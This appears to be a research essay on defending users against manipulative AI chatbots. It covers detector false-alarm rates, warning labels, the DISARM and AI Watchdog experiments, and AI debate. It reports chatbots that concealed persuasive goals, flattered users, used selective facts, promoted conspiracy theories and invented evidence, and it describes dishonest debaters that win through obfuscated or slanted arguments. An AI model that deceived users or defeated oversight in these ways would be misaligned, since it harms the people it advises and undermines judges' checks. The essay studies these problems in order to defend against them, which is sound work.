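Suppose 1% of messages are manipulative, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of manipulative messages and 90% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary messages, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. Someone who reads 50 AI messages a day would get about five false alarms a day and a correct one roughly every other day.

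Catching more manipulation would hardly help. Even a detector that caught all 100 manipulative messages would be right in only 9% of its alarms if it still flagged 10% of the ordinary ones. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| Ordinary messages wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
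| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

AI Watchdog's detector wrongly flagged about a quarter of the ordinary messages as manipulative. At that rate, if only 1% of messages were manipulative, between 3% and 4% of its flags would be correct.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their dataset. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to search a large collection of film dialogue for manipulation, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. They judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative. On the finished test set, where most dialogues were manipulative, the same model was right about 79% of the dialogues it flagged. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets of dialogues.

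Nobody knows what share of messages are manipulative, and 1% may be too low for some chatbots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2025 study in which manipulation often emerged even when the chatbot's instructions seemed harmless. A shop also has more to gain from manipulation by its sales chatbot than a company does from manipulation by a chatbot that tidies spreadsheets. If 20% of the sales chatbot's messages were manipulative, 69% of the 90% detector's alarms would be correct. A sensible defender would therefore consider who runs the chatbot and what they stand to gain, and would require stronger evidence before raising an alarm about the spreadsheet chatbot.

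An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful as a first filter. A flagged message is eight times as likely as an average message to be manipulative, so it may be worth a slower and more expensive check. If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 45% of the messages flagged by both would be manipulative. In practice, the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging honest people who feel strongly about something.

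### Why phone scams are easier

Detecting a phone scam is in some ways a simpler problem. Suppose a caller says he is from your bank's fraud department and asks you to move your savings into a "safe account". Software that listens to the call can identify the scam from the request alone, because real banks don't ask customers to do this. It doesn't have to decide whether the caller's tone is manipulative, so it should detect a polite scammer as well as a bullying one.

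This also helps reduce false alarms. Many honest people flatter, frighten or hurry others, but very few ask for payment in gift cards or for the security code a bank has just sent. A detector that looks for such requests is more likely to reach the bottom row of the table than one that looks for emotional pressure.

Developers can also find out when the detector was wrong. The bank can confirm whether it made the call, and victims usually discover that their money is gone. Developers can use these outcomes to improve the detector, without relying on several people to agree on whether a sentence feels manipulative.

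Some scams are harder to catch because the request comes late. A romance scammer may be friendly for weeks before mentioning money, and the early messages may look like the start of any friendship. HRGuard includes scenarios of this kind, which it calls financial grooming, as well as attempts to move the victim to a private channel. A detector that responds only to the request can still prevent the loss if it catches the request before the victim pays, but it may miss the request if the conversation has already moved to another app.

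A company's assistant with a hidden sales target can recommend a product the company sells, at its real price, without impersonating anyone or asking for anything unusual. A detector that excels at catching scams could therefore be nearly useless against it.

### What the message leaves out

Manipulation is hardest to detect when it uses true but selective information. In the washing-machine conversation, a fact-checker would find no false sentences, and a detector for pressure or flattery would find neither. A detector could notice that the assistant dodged the question about breakdowns, but people often give slightly evasive answers for innocent reasons, and a more careful assistant would have made the evasion less obvious.

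The defender could instead check whether the reply includes what a well-informed friend would have mentioned. It would work out which decision the user faces, list the facts that could change that decision, look them up, and compare them with the reply. The warranty costs £90 and saves the buyer £300 if the drum fails. Ignoring the other repairs, it pays for itself on average only if more than 30% of machines need a new drum within five years. The failure rate is therefore the most important fact. The exact figure is one in twenty, but the defender only has to establish that it is well below 30%.

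Looking up the two listings would also have worked on AI Watchdog's hotels, because the hotel the chatbot favoured had a lower Google rating and a higher price. The detector looked for lopsided descriptions, so it could have missed a chatbot that described both hotels at equal length and with equal warmth but left out the ratings and prices. A defender that checked the listings would have caught that omission however the chatbot worded its advice.

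This is an easy case because the favoured hotel was worse on both price and rating. If it had been cheaper but worse rated, the missing facts wouldn't show which hotel the user should choose, though the user would probably still want to know them. In politics, people disagree about which facts are relevant. A supporter of a new tax might leave out its effect on investment, and an opponent might leave out what the money would pay for. A defender that decided which of these omissions to report would be taking a position.

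Some facts are also unavailable to a defender. For example, only the shop may know how often its machines fail. The defender could at least point out that the assistant hasn't given the failure rate and suggest that the buyer ask for it.

False alarms are also a serious problem. A detector that treated every omission as a sign of manipulation would flag almost everything. Counting only omissions of facts that could change the person's decision would reduce false alarms, but honest advisers sometimes forget those facts too.

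A defender can avoid much of this problem by supplying the missing fact without accusing anyone. For example, telling a buyer that about one machine in twenty needs a new drum within five years helps her whether the shop hid the figure or the assistant never had it. If the defender is wrong about what matters to her, the only harm is that she reads an unnecessary sentence.

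## Do warnings help people resist?

A notice that chatbots can have hidden instructions is accurate for almost any chatbot, but it doesn't help people decide which sentences to doubt. Three experiments from 2026 tested warnings that differed mainly in how much information the software had about the manipulation. One used a general notice, another a working but fallible detector, and the third notices based on the manipulator's own plans.

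### A general notice

Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* tests the simplest warning, a four-sentence notice that people can prompt language models to persuade. Some participants read the notice, and then everyone had at least three exchanges with a model that was trying to change their mind.

In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers scored people's views on a 100-point scale that combined four opinion questions with a decision about which of two charities should get $100. People who had read the notice ended up 1.8 points further from the chatbot's position than people who hadn't. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general notice reduced the change in their attitudes by 3.2 points. For a third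 group, who were also told which side the chatbot would argue, the reduction was 3.5 points.

When the researchers pooled the two studies, the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The general notice alone cut it by 45.9%.

This percentage is less certain than it looks. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, while attitudes in the unwarned groups moved by about 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. The two pooling methods can give different answers because they weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (it could be anything from 0.5 to 16.3). The percentage may also be too low. Some of the movement was probably extreme answers becoming milder, which a warning can't prevent, so the notice may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the total movement. "About half" is a fair guess,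 but I wouldn't be surprised by a quarter.

The evidence that naming the chatbot's side added nothing is also fairly weak. The estimate for each warning had a margin of error of more than three points, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Still, the result is evidence against the broadest version of the parity claim, because some protection needs no detector. But this protection is limited. If a future persuader were twice as effective, a notice that halved its effect would leave people as exposed as unwarned people are today. A persuader could also adapt to the notice, for example by agreeing that people should be careful with AI and then linking to sources that support its carefully chosen facts.

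### AI labels and warnings of intent

Lawmakers have mostly required AI labels, which show what wrote a message, rather than warnings of intent, which state what the message is for. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated written argument about one of four policies that few people have strong feelings about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI-label and no-label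 groups was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

People noticed the labels, and 92% of those who saw one believed it. But Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and their label referred to an "expert" AI. A plainer or more sceptical label might have done more to help people resist.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared labeling a chatbot as AI with warning people of its intent. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The instructions cut the average shift in attitudes by about half. The label alone made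 no real difference, with an average shift of 13.1 points compared with 12.6 for no disclosure.

The label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to one, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label must have given many readers new information, and it still made no difference.

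A better explanation may be that an argument is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. The origin of a photograph matters much more, because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody was there to take it. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels made people less likely to believe the claims that AI-generated images implied. The effects were modest, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

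If a chatbot has been instructed to persuade, people have reason to suspect that it chose its facts to suit one side. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they weren't just leaving the conversation early.

Orchinik and Rand found that naming the chatbot's side had no benefit over a general warning about persuasion, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that it did have a benefit over a bare AI label. Both results would make sense if most of the benefit came from realising that the chatbot may be trying to persuade. That would make defence easier, because anyone can publish a general notice, whereas a specific disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and a scammer won't provide one.

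Disclosing a commercial interest may help less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the influence of AI systems that promoted products. Shoppers see that word every day, and it doesn't show how the advice has been slanted. The washing-machine buyer might see the label above the chat and still assume that the assistant would have mentioned the repair rate if it mattered.

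### Notices based on the manipulator's plans

Smith and colleagues tested far more detailed warnings in their experiment with DISARM. They recruited 488 Americans and let each choose from topics on which their beliefs were weak and uncertain. A chatbot based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then tried to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an aim. For instance, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

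Each person sent seven to ten messages. For 238 people, DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged the earlier replies that had used a tactic, so people could see that the manipulation had begun while the conversation still felt ordinary. After a short tutorial, the interface stayed in the background. People could open the tags for details, or open a summary of the whole conversation, modelled on a nutrition label.

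People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief. People with it moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less.

Because DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans, this result shows what such notices could do if detection were perfect. A real detector would have to guess the chatbot's aim and would make mistakes.

It is unclear how much DISARM's tags and explanations contributed. Everybody who used it also saw a compulsory opening notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that such a notice might have a large effect by itself. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the interface's parts. A third group that saw only the opening notice would have shown how much the tags and explanations added, and so how much a good detector helps.

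The 78% could also understate DISARM's effect, because people's initial agreement was low and would probably have risen a little without any persuasion. If it would have risen three points anyway, DISARM prevented nearly all the actual persuasion.

The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to act on its advice. Trust in its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people saw its advice as more biased. Their confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points with or without DISARM, so even those who mostly resisted the chatbot became more confident.

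Smith and colleagues also studied how the warned participants replied. About 40% of their 1,927 messages, such as polite thank-yous or follow-up questions, showed no resistance. Participants argued with the advice in 28% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. The people who resisted least tended to move furthest towards the harmful belief. This doesn't show that arguing back protected the others, since people who find a chatbot unconvincing are probably more inclined to argue with it.

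### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

Of the three experiments, only AI Watchdog used a real detector to decide when to warn people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris with a chatbot's help and then research a work presentation on social media. The chatbot's script contained ten dark patterns, each followed by a choice, such as which hotel to book. The researchers measured compliance, the share of these choices in which people picked the option the chatbot steered them toward.

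The defender was a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat. When the detector found a dark pattern, the dog barked and showed the name of the suspected pattern, along with a question meant to make the person reconsider. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups received a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message as practice. Each group had 30 people.

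| Warning | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| During the chat, can be dismissed | 53.7% |
| During the chat, needs a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing practice | 59.3% |

Only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant reduction. The clearest example was the choice of hotel, where 15 people in the unwarned group, or half, picked the worse hotel that the chatbot promoted, compared with four in the dismissable-warning group.

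The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some earlier experiments. The difference between the two groups that got warnings during the chat could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the compulsory reply backfired. The three less successful designs also lowered compliance by 9 to 12 percentage points. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, so a larger study might find that some of these designs work.

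The main preregistered outcome was whether participants flagged messages that seemed manipulative. Eighty percent never flagged any of the scripted patterns, and none of the warnings significantly increased flagging. People who got the dismissable warning followed the chatbot's advice less often than people who got no warning, but they reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards.

This may mean that people can resist manipulation without consciously identifying it. But flagging is a poor measure of what the warned groups noticed, because someone who has just been warned has little reason to click a flag as well.

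The experiment had other weaknesses. Nobody paid for the hotel or gave the presentation, so people had little reason to check the advice. The last dark pattern in each task came on the final turn, where people left 18% of the choices unanswered. The researchers counted these as refusals, so some of the apparent resistance may have come from people who were tired or had stopped paying attention.

It's encouraging that the dismissable warnings worked even though about a third of the detector's alarms were false. But the study took only 30 to 40 minutes, and if a detector warned them about nearly half of all replies, most people would probably turn it off within a week. Repeated warnings also tend to lose their effect, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that varying their appearance slows this.

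### Why the results can't be ranked

DISARM's 78%, the general notice's 48% and AI Watchdog's 25% (a relative reduction, from 71.7% to 53.7%) aren't directly comparable. Two of them describe changes in stated beliefs and the third describes choices. The chatbots also differed in how hard they tried to persuade people and in their topics. DISARM's chatbot tried to persuade people of something harmful on topics where their views were weak, while Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued about gun control and immigration, on which many people already have firm opinions.

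The comparison with AI Watchdog is especially misleading, because some people would have chosen the promoted options anyway. A warning can't be expected to remove choices that the chatbot didn't cause, so the right percentage depends on how many there were. The experiment didn't measure this, but the arithmetic shows how much it matters:

| Would have chosen the option anyway | Increase caused by the chatbot (points) | Share of the increase removed by the warning |
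|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.7 | 25% |
| 20% | 51.7 | 35% |
| 40% | 31.7 | 57% |
| 50% | 21.7 | 83% |

If half the choices would have matched the chatbot's goal without manipulation, AI Watchdog appears to have done better than DISARM. To find out which defence works best, researchers would have to test all three on the same people, against the same chatbot, and include a group that talked to a neutral chatbot. It would also help to give DISARM a real detector, since detection mistakes affected AI Watchdog but not DISARM.

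### When people distrust the AI and follow it anyway

A warning can make people suspicious without protecting them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group saw that warning plus a statement that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

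The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. But the warnings didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit, though their sample was large enough to detect the drop in trust.

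Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also accept that flattery influences others without believing that it influences them.

Another, simpler reason is probably that people who ignore a flattering chatbot still hold the opinion it was encouraging, because they held it to begin with. A warning gives someone grounds to keep their original opinion when a chatbot argues against it. But someone who wrongly thinks a quarrel was all their sister's fault needs to hear the sister's side, which a warning banner can't supply.

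So general warnings should work better against political persuaders and pushy salespeople than against flatterers.

### Discerning or merely sceptical?

People are discerning if they resist misleading persuasion but still accept sound arguments, and merely sceptical if they resist both equally. The three experiments can't distinguish discernment from scepticism, because none measured how its warnings affected persuasion by an honest and accurate chatbot.

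The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues can illustrate the difference. People got 70.2% of the questions right without Claude. The first row below gives the actual results with Claude, and the other two show what would happen under two imaginary warnings.

| | Correct when Claude argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
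| Warning that halves all of Claude's influence | 76.3% | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Warning that halves only its misleading influence | 82.4% | 62.7% | 72.5% |

The warning that only makes people more sceptical barely helps here, because they lose about as much by ignoring good advice as they gain by ignoring bad advice. If Claude had argued for the right answer four times out of five, this warning would have lowered the average score from 76.9% to 73.6%. But a study that tested it only when Claude argued for wrong answers would report that it cut AI persuasion by half.

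Orchinik and Rand offer some evidence that their notice didn't make people generally sceptical. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance. But people may keep their trust in AI as a whole and still discount everything a particular chatbot tells them, including what is true. The notice's effect also didn't vary significantly across topics or types of appeal. If the notice had made people more discerning, one might expect it to weaken emotional appeals more than factual ones, although the studies may have been too small to show this. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing warnings like theirs on beneficial persuasion, such as conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

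DISARM's results are just as ambiguous. Its users rated the chatbot lower on everything the researchers asked about, including how capable it was. That was reasonable, since the chatbot was manipulating them. But a real detector would sometimes show the same notices by mistake, which might damage a good adviser's reputation.

Other research suggests that disclosure can make people too sceptical. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or written by a human. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. People might react the same way to a government that openly used a chatbot to explain a vaccination programme.

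Research on misinformation is more encouraging. Psychologists have tried "inoculating" people by showing them weakened examples of manipulative techniques in advance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which inoculation helped people spot emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that can answer objections.

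AI Watchdog's conversations would allow a better test because they also included choices after ordinary, helpful replies. If warned people followed the harmless suggestions as often as unwarned people did, but followed the manipulative ones less often, the warnings would have made them more discerning. Researchers could test the general notice by giving it to half the participants in a quiz like Liu and colleagues'.

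Until somebody runs such tests, the case for a general warning depends on where people see it. Someone who doubts a stranger's unexpected message about an investment loses almost nothing, because the offer is very unlikely to be worth having. A patient who asks a reliable chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has much more to lose if a warning makes them ignore the answer.

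## Does a second AI arguing the other side help?

A warning may make people doubt an AI shopping assistant that recommends a warranty on a washing machine, but it can't give them facts such as how often the drum fails. A second AI that argued against the warranty could provide those facts. According to an old argument in economics, the second AI might not need to be on the buyer's side, as long as its goal was the opposite of the shop's.

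### Rivals who know the same facts

Suppose the buyer hears from two advocates. The shop's assistant wants her to buy the £90 warranty, and a rival wants her to keep the money. Each can keep quiet about a fact but can't invent one, and both know these four:

| Fact | Who gains if she hears it |
|---|---|
| A new drum costs £300 to fit, and the warranty covers it | The shop |
| The drum is the most common repair | The shop |
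| One machine in twenty needs a new drum within five years | The rival |
| Other repairs are rare and cheap | The rival |

If only the shop's assistant speaks, the buyer hears just the facts that help the shop and probably buys. When the rival also speaks, the shop can't hide the failure rate, because the rival gains by mentioning it. Every fact helps one advocate or the other, so the buyer hears all four. She can then see that the drum cover is worth about £15 (a twentieth of £300), although neither advocate was trying to inform her.

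*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when this holds for information that the listener can verify. A shrewd, well-informed buyer might not need the rival. She could reason that the shop would have mentioned a high failure rate to sell the warranty, and infer from its silence that the rate is low. Most people don't reason like this. Competition can still protect them if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, but Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't enough in general.

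*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example where competition makes people less informed. Two companies each make a drug that works well for one patient in five, and nobody knows in advance for which patients. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either run a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work well for them, or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy one company's drug.

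| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company runs the test | 20% | 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. So both reveal nothing and each sells to 25% of patients, though each would have sold to 34% if they had agreed to run the tests.

The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would like to show patients where its rival's drug fails. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can't reduce information if each party alone can reveal as much as all of them together. So two shops' assistants that have only their own machines' failure rates might both withhold them, while a defender that can look up either shop's figures could reveal both. Competition also has some experimental support. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021)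 found in a laboratory test that two competing senders who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than one did.

Even directly opposed advocates may not help if they can lie. The shop's assistant could claim that 60% of machines need a new drum. A buyer who can't check might average that with the rival's 5%, value the cover at about £98, and buy it. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, so the rival would soon have a reason to claim that drums never fail.

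The argument also fails if the listener can't take everything in. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages. Suppose the shop's assistant adds 36 true but trivial facts, such as the grade of steel in the drum, and the buyer remembers four of the 40 at random. Her chance of remembering the failure rate is then 10%. A good rival would tell her which fact matters, but the shop's assistant can say the same about the fact it prefers. The assumption that useful information can't be drowned out looks particularly doubtful for AI, because AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come largely from the volume of its claims.

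### AI systems as debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a person decides which answer is right, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would lose because a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

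The judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. In a chess position, for example, one system might say a move wins and the other that it loses. An ordinary player can't examine the billions of ways the game could continue, but the two systems can play it out, each choosing its best replies, and the player only has to see who is checkmated. The 2018 paper shows mathematically that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that need a manageable amount of memory but may need an astronomical amount of time.

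Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this theory leaves out many important considerations. Their only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and they wanted tests with people and ordinary language as soon as possible.

When a defender argues with a persuader, the user becomes the judge of a debate, but that debate may be less fair than the one in the proposal. Debate researchers normally use two equally capable systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that outside the laboratory, a campaign with the most capable AI could beat a rival that has a stronger case. The user also has other things to do, and may have opened the chat to shop.

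### One adviser or two?

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In the debates, two AIs with access to the story argued for the two answers over three rounds. For comparison, judges also questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with the debate.

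Khan and colleagues gave the judges two kinds of help that people rarely have elsewhere. Software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, which made it harder to invent evidence, and a combined limit of 900 words kept either debater from overwhelming the other with text. The experiment therefore came close to meeting the economists' assumptions, which most persuaders have no reason to follow. The researchers also selected the judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their explanations.

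In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on several kinds of task. Judges again did better with two opposing advisers than with one, but Kenton and colleagues pointed out that a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. They also looked for strong evidence that debate clearly improves on judges answering without any adviser, and didn't find it.

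Newer experiments have tested human judges on factual questions without a hidden story:

| Study | One adviser: accuracy before and after | Two advisers: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about Covid with help from AI advisers. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers could cite sources, and participants could question them. Both groups became about seven points more accurate after hearing two advisers argue opposite sides. With only one adviser, the mainstream group became less accurate but the sceptics still improved by five points, so adding a second adviser helped the sceptics much less.

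In the study's combined figures, people with one adviser were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. People with two opposing advisers were right 70% of the time. The second adviser therefore improved accuracy when the first was wrong, but would have reduced it when the first was right. On these figures, adding an opponent helps only if the first adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

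A defender that automatically contradicted every chatbot would therefore do harm when the chatbot was reliable. It would do better to object only when it had a good reason, but it would then have to judge the chatbot's claims itself, which debate was supposed to leave to the person.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to choose between a true and a false statement about how the United States regulated them. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in messages of at most 100 words.

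Accuracy rose by 16 points, but only to 58%, not much better than tossing a coin. Because this group started below 50%, more than half of its improvement could have come from people who had been wrong starting to guess instead. Each of the experiment's five conditions had only about 100 people, so the nine-point gap in final scores between one and two advisers could be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that people with two advisers made a statistically significant improvement, while people with one adviser didn't improve at all.

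When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Someone with little time might want another AI to read the debate and choose the winner, but results for AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may have been due to chance.

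### Slanted arguments still work

A persuader can gain by slanting its case even when a rival can reply. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to include logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra material or repeated references to information the reader had seen early on.

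Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. Rewriting one side's argument with jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Jargon may typically have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge. They also didn't test people with only one AI adviser, so the result doesn't show that adding a second is useless.

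Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had slanted its arguments. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A defender that could point out the slant might therefore help, although the people who noticed it may have been more careful readers.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than slant. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is worrying for a defender that replies to a persuader's messages, since it always speaks second. But there were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of the difference may be that two of them were easier.

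Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that pointing people to something they can check favours the truth. It also suggests that a defender should sometimes direct people to the evidence instead of making a long argument.

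### Does the truth have an advantage?

Debate depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood, as it was in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. When they made the debaters more persuasive, by having them write several drafts and choosing the best, AI judges became more accurate. Both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more. Making a single adviser more persuasive in the same way made the judges less accurate.

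Research on conspiracy theories at first seemed to support the same conclusion. In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This might have been because facts are especially persuasive, or only because AI is.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

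| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth, but it produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

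Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by about 60% and had little effect on arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, often arguing against it while laying out the facts. When the AI did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by using true facts in misleading ways.

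An accuracy instruction also won't stop someone who wants to deceive, because whoever runs the persuading AI chooses its instructions. Safeguards built into the model are harder to avoid. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

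The most direct evidence that a second AI helps comes from a follow-up to the first experiment. The researchers told people who had talked to the promoting AI that it had misled them, and a new conversation then corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started.

A defending AI would have a harder time in ordinary use than in these experiments. The researchers corrected the deception straight after it happened and could say with authority that the AI had been misleading, and the persuader couldn't reply. A shop's AI assistant would probably respond that the defender was exaggerating. Nobody in these experiments heard both AIs argue in the same conversation.

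The truth may have more of an advantage in what people share than in what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for the theory, the proportion rose by at most about nine points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that this could give the truth an advantage where AI systems compete on both sides, though nobody published the posts in the experiment.

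### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also win by making its argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. A December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites that post.

Suppose a persuader defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is right. Exactly one step is wrong, but it looks like the others. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If it picks a step at random, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. If it says that each step is 99% likely to be right, it sounds as if it's conceding.

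*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example from mathematics to show how someone can know that a claim is false without knowing where it fails. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, which means that smaller numbers divide it exactly, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding those smaller numbers. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime and split that claim into thousands of smaller ones, each about whether a certain range is free of divisors. At least one of these smaller claims must be false, but neither debater may be able to tell which. The judge could run the test on the number, but no such test exists for an argument about tax policy.

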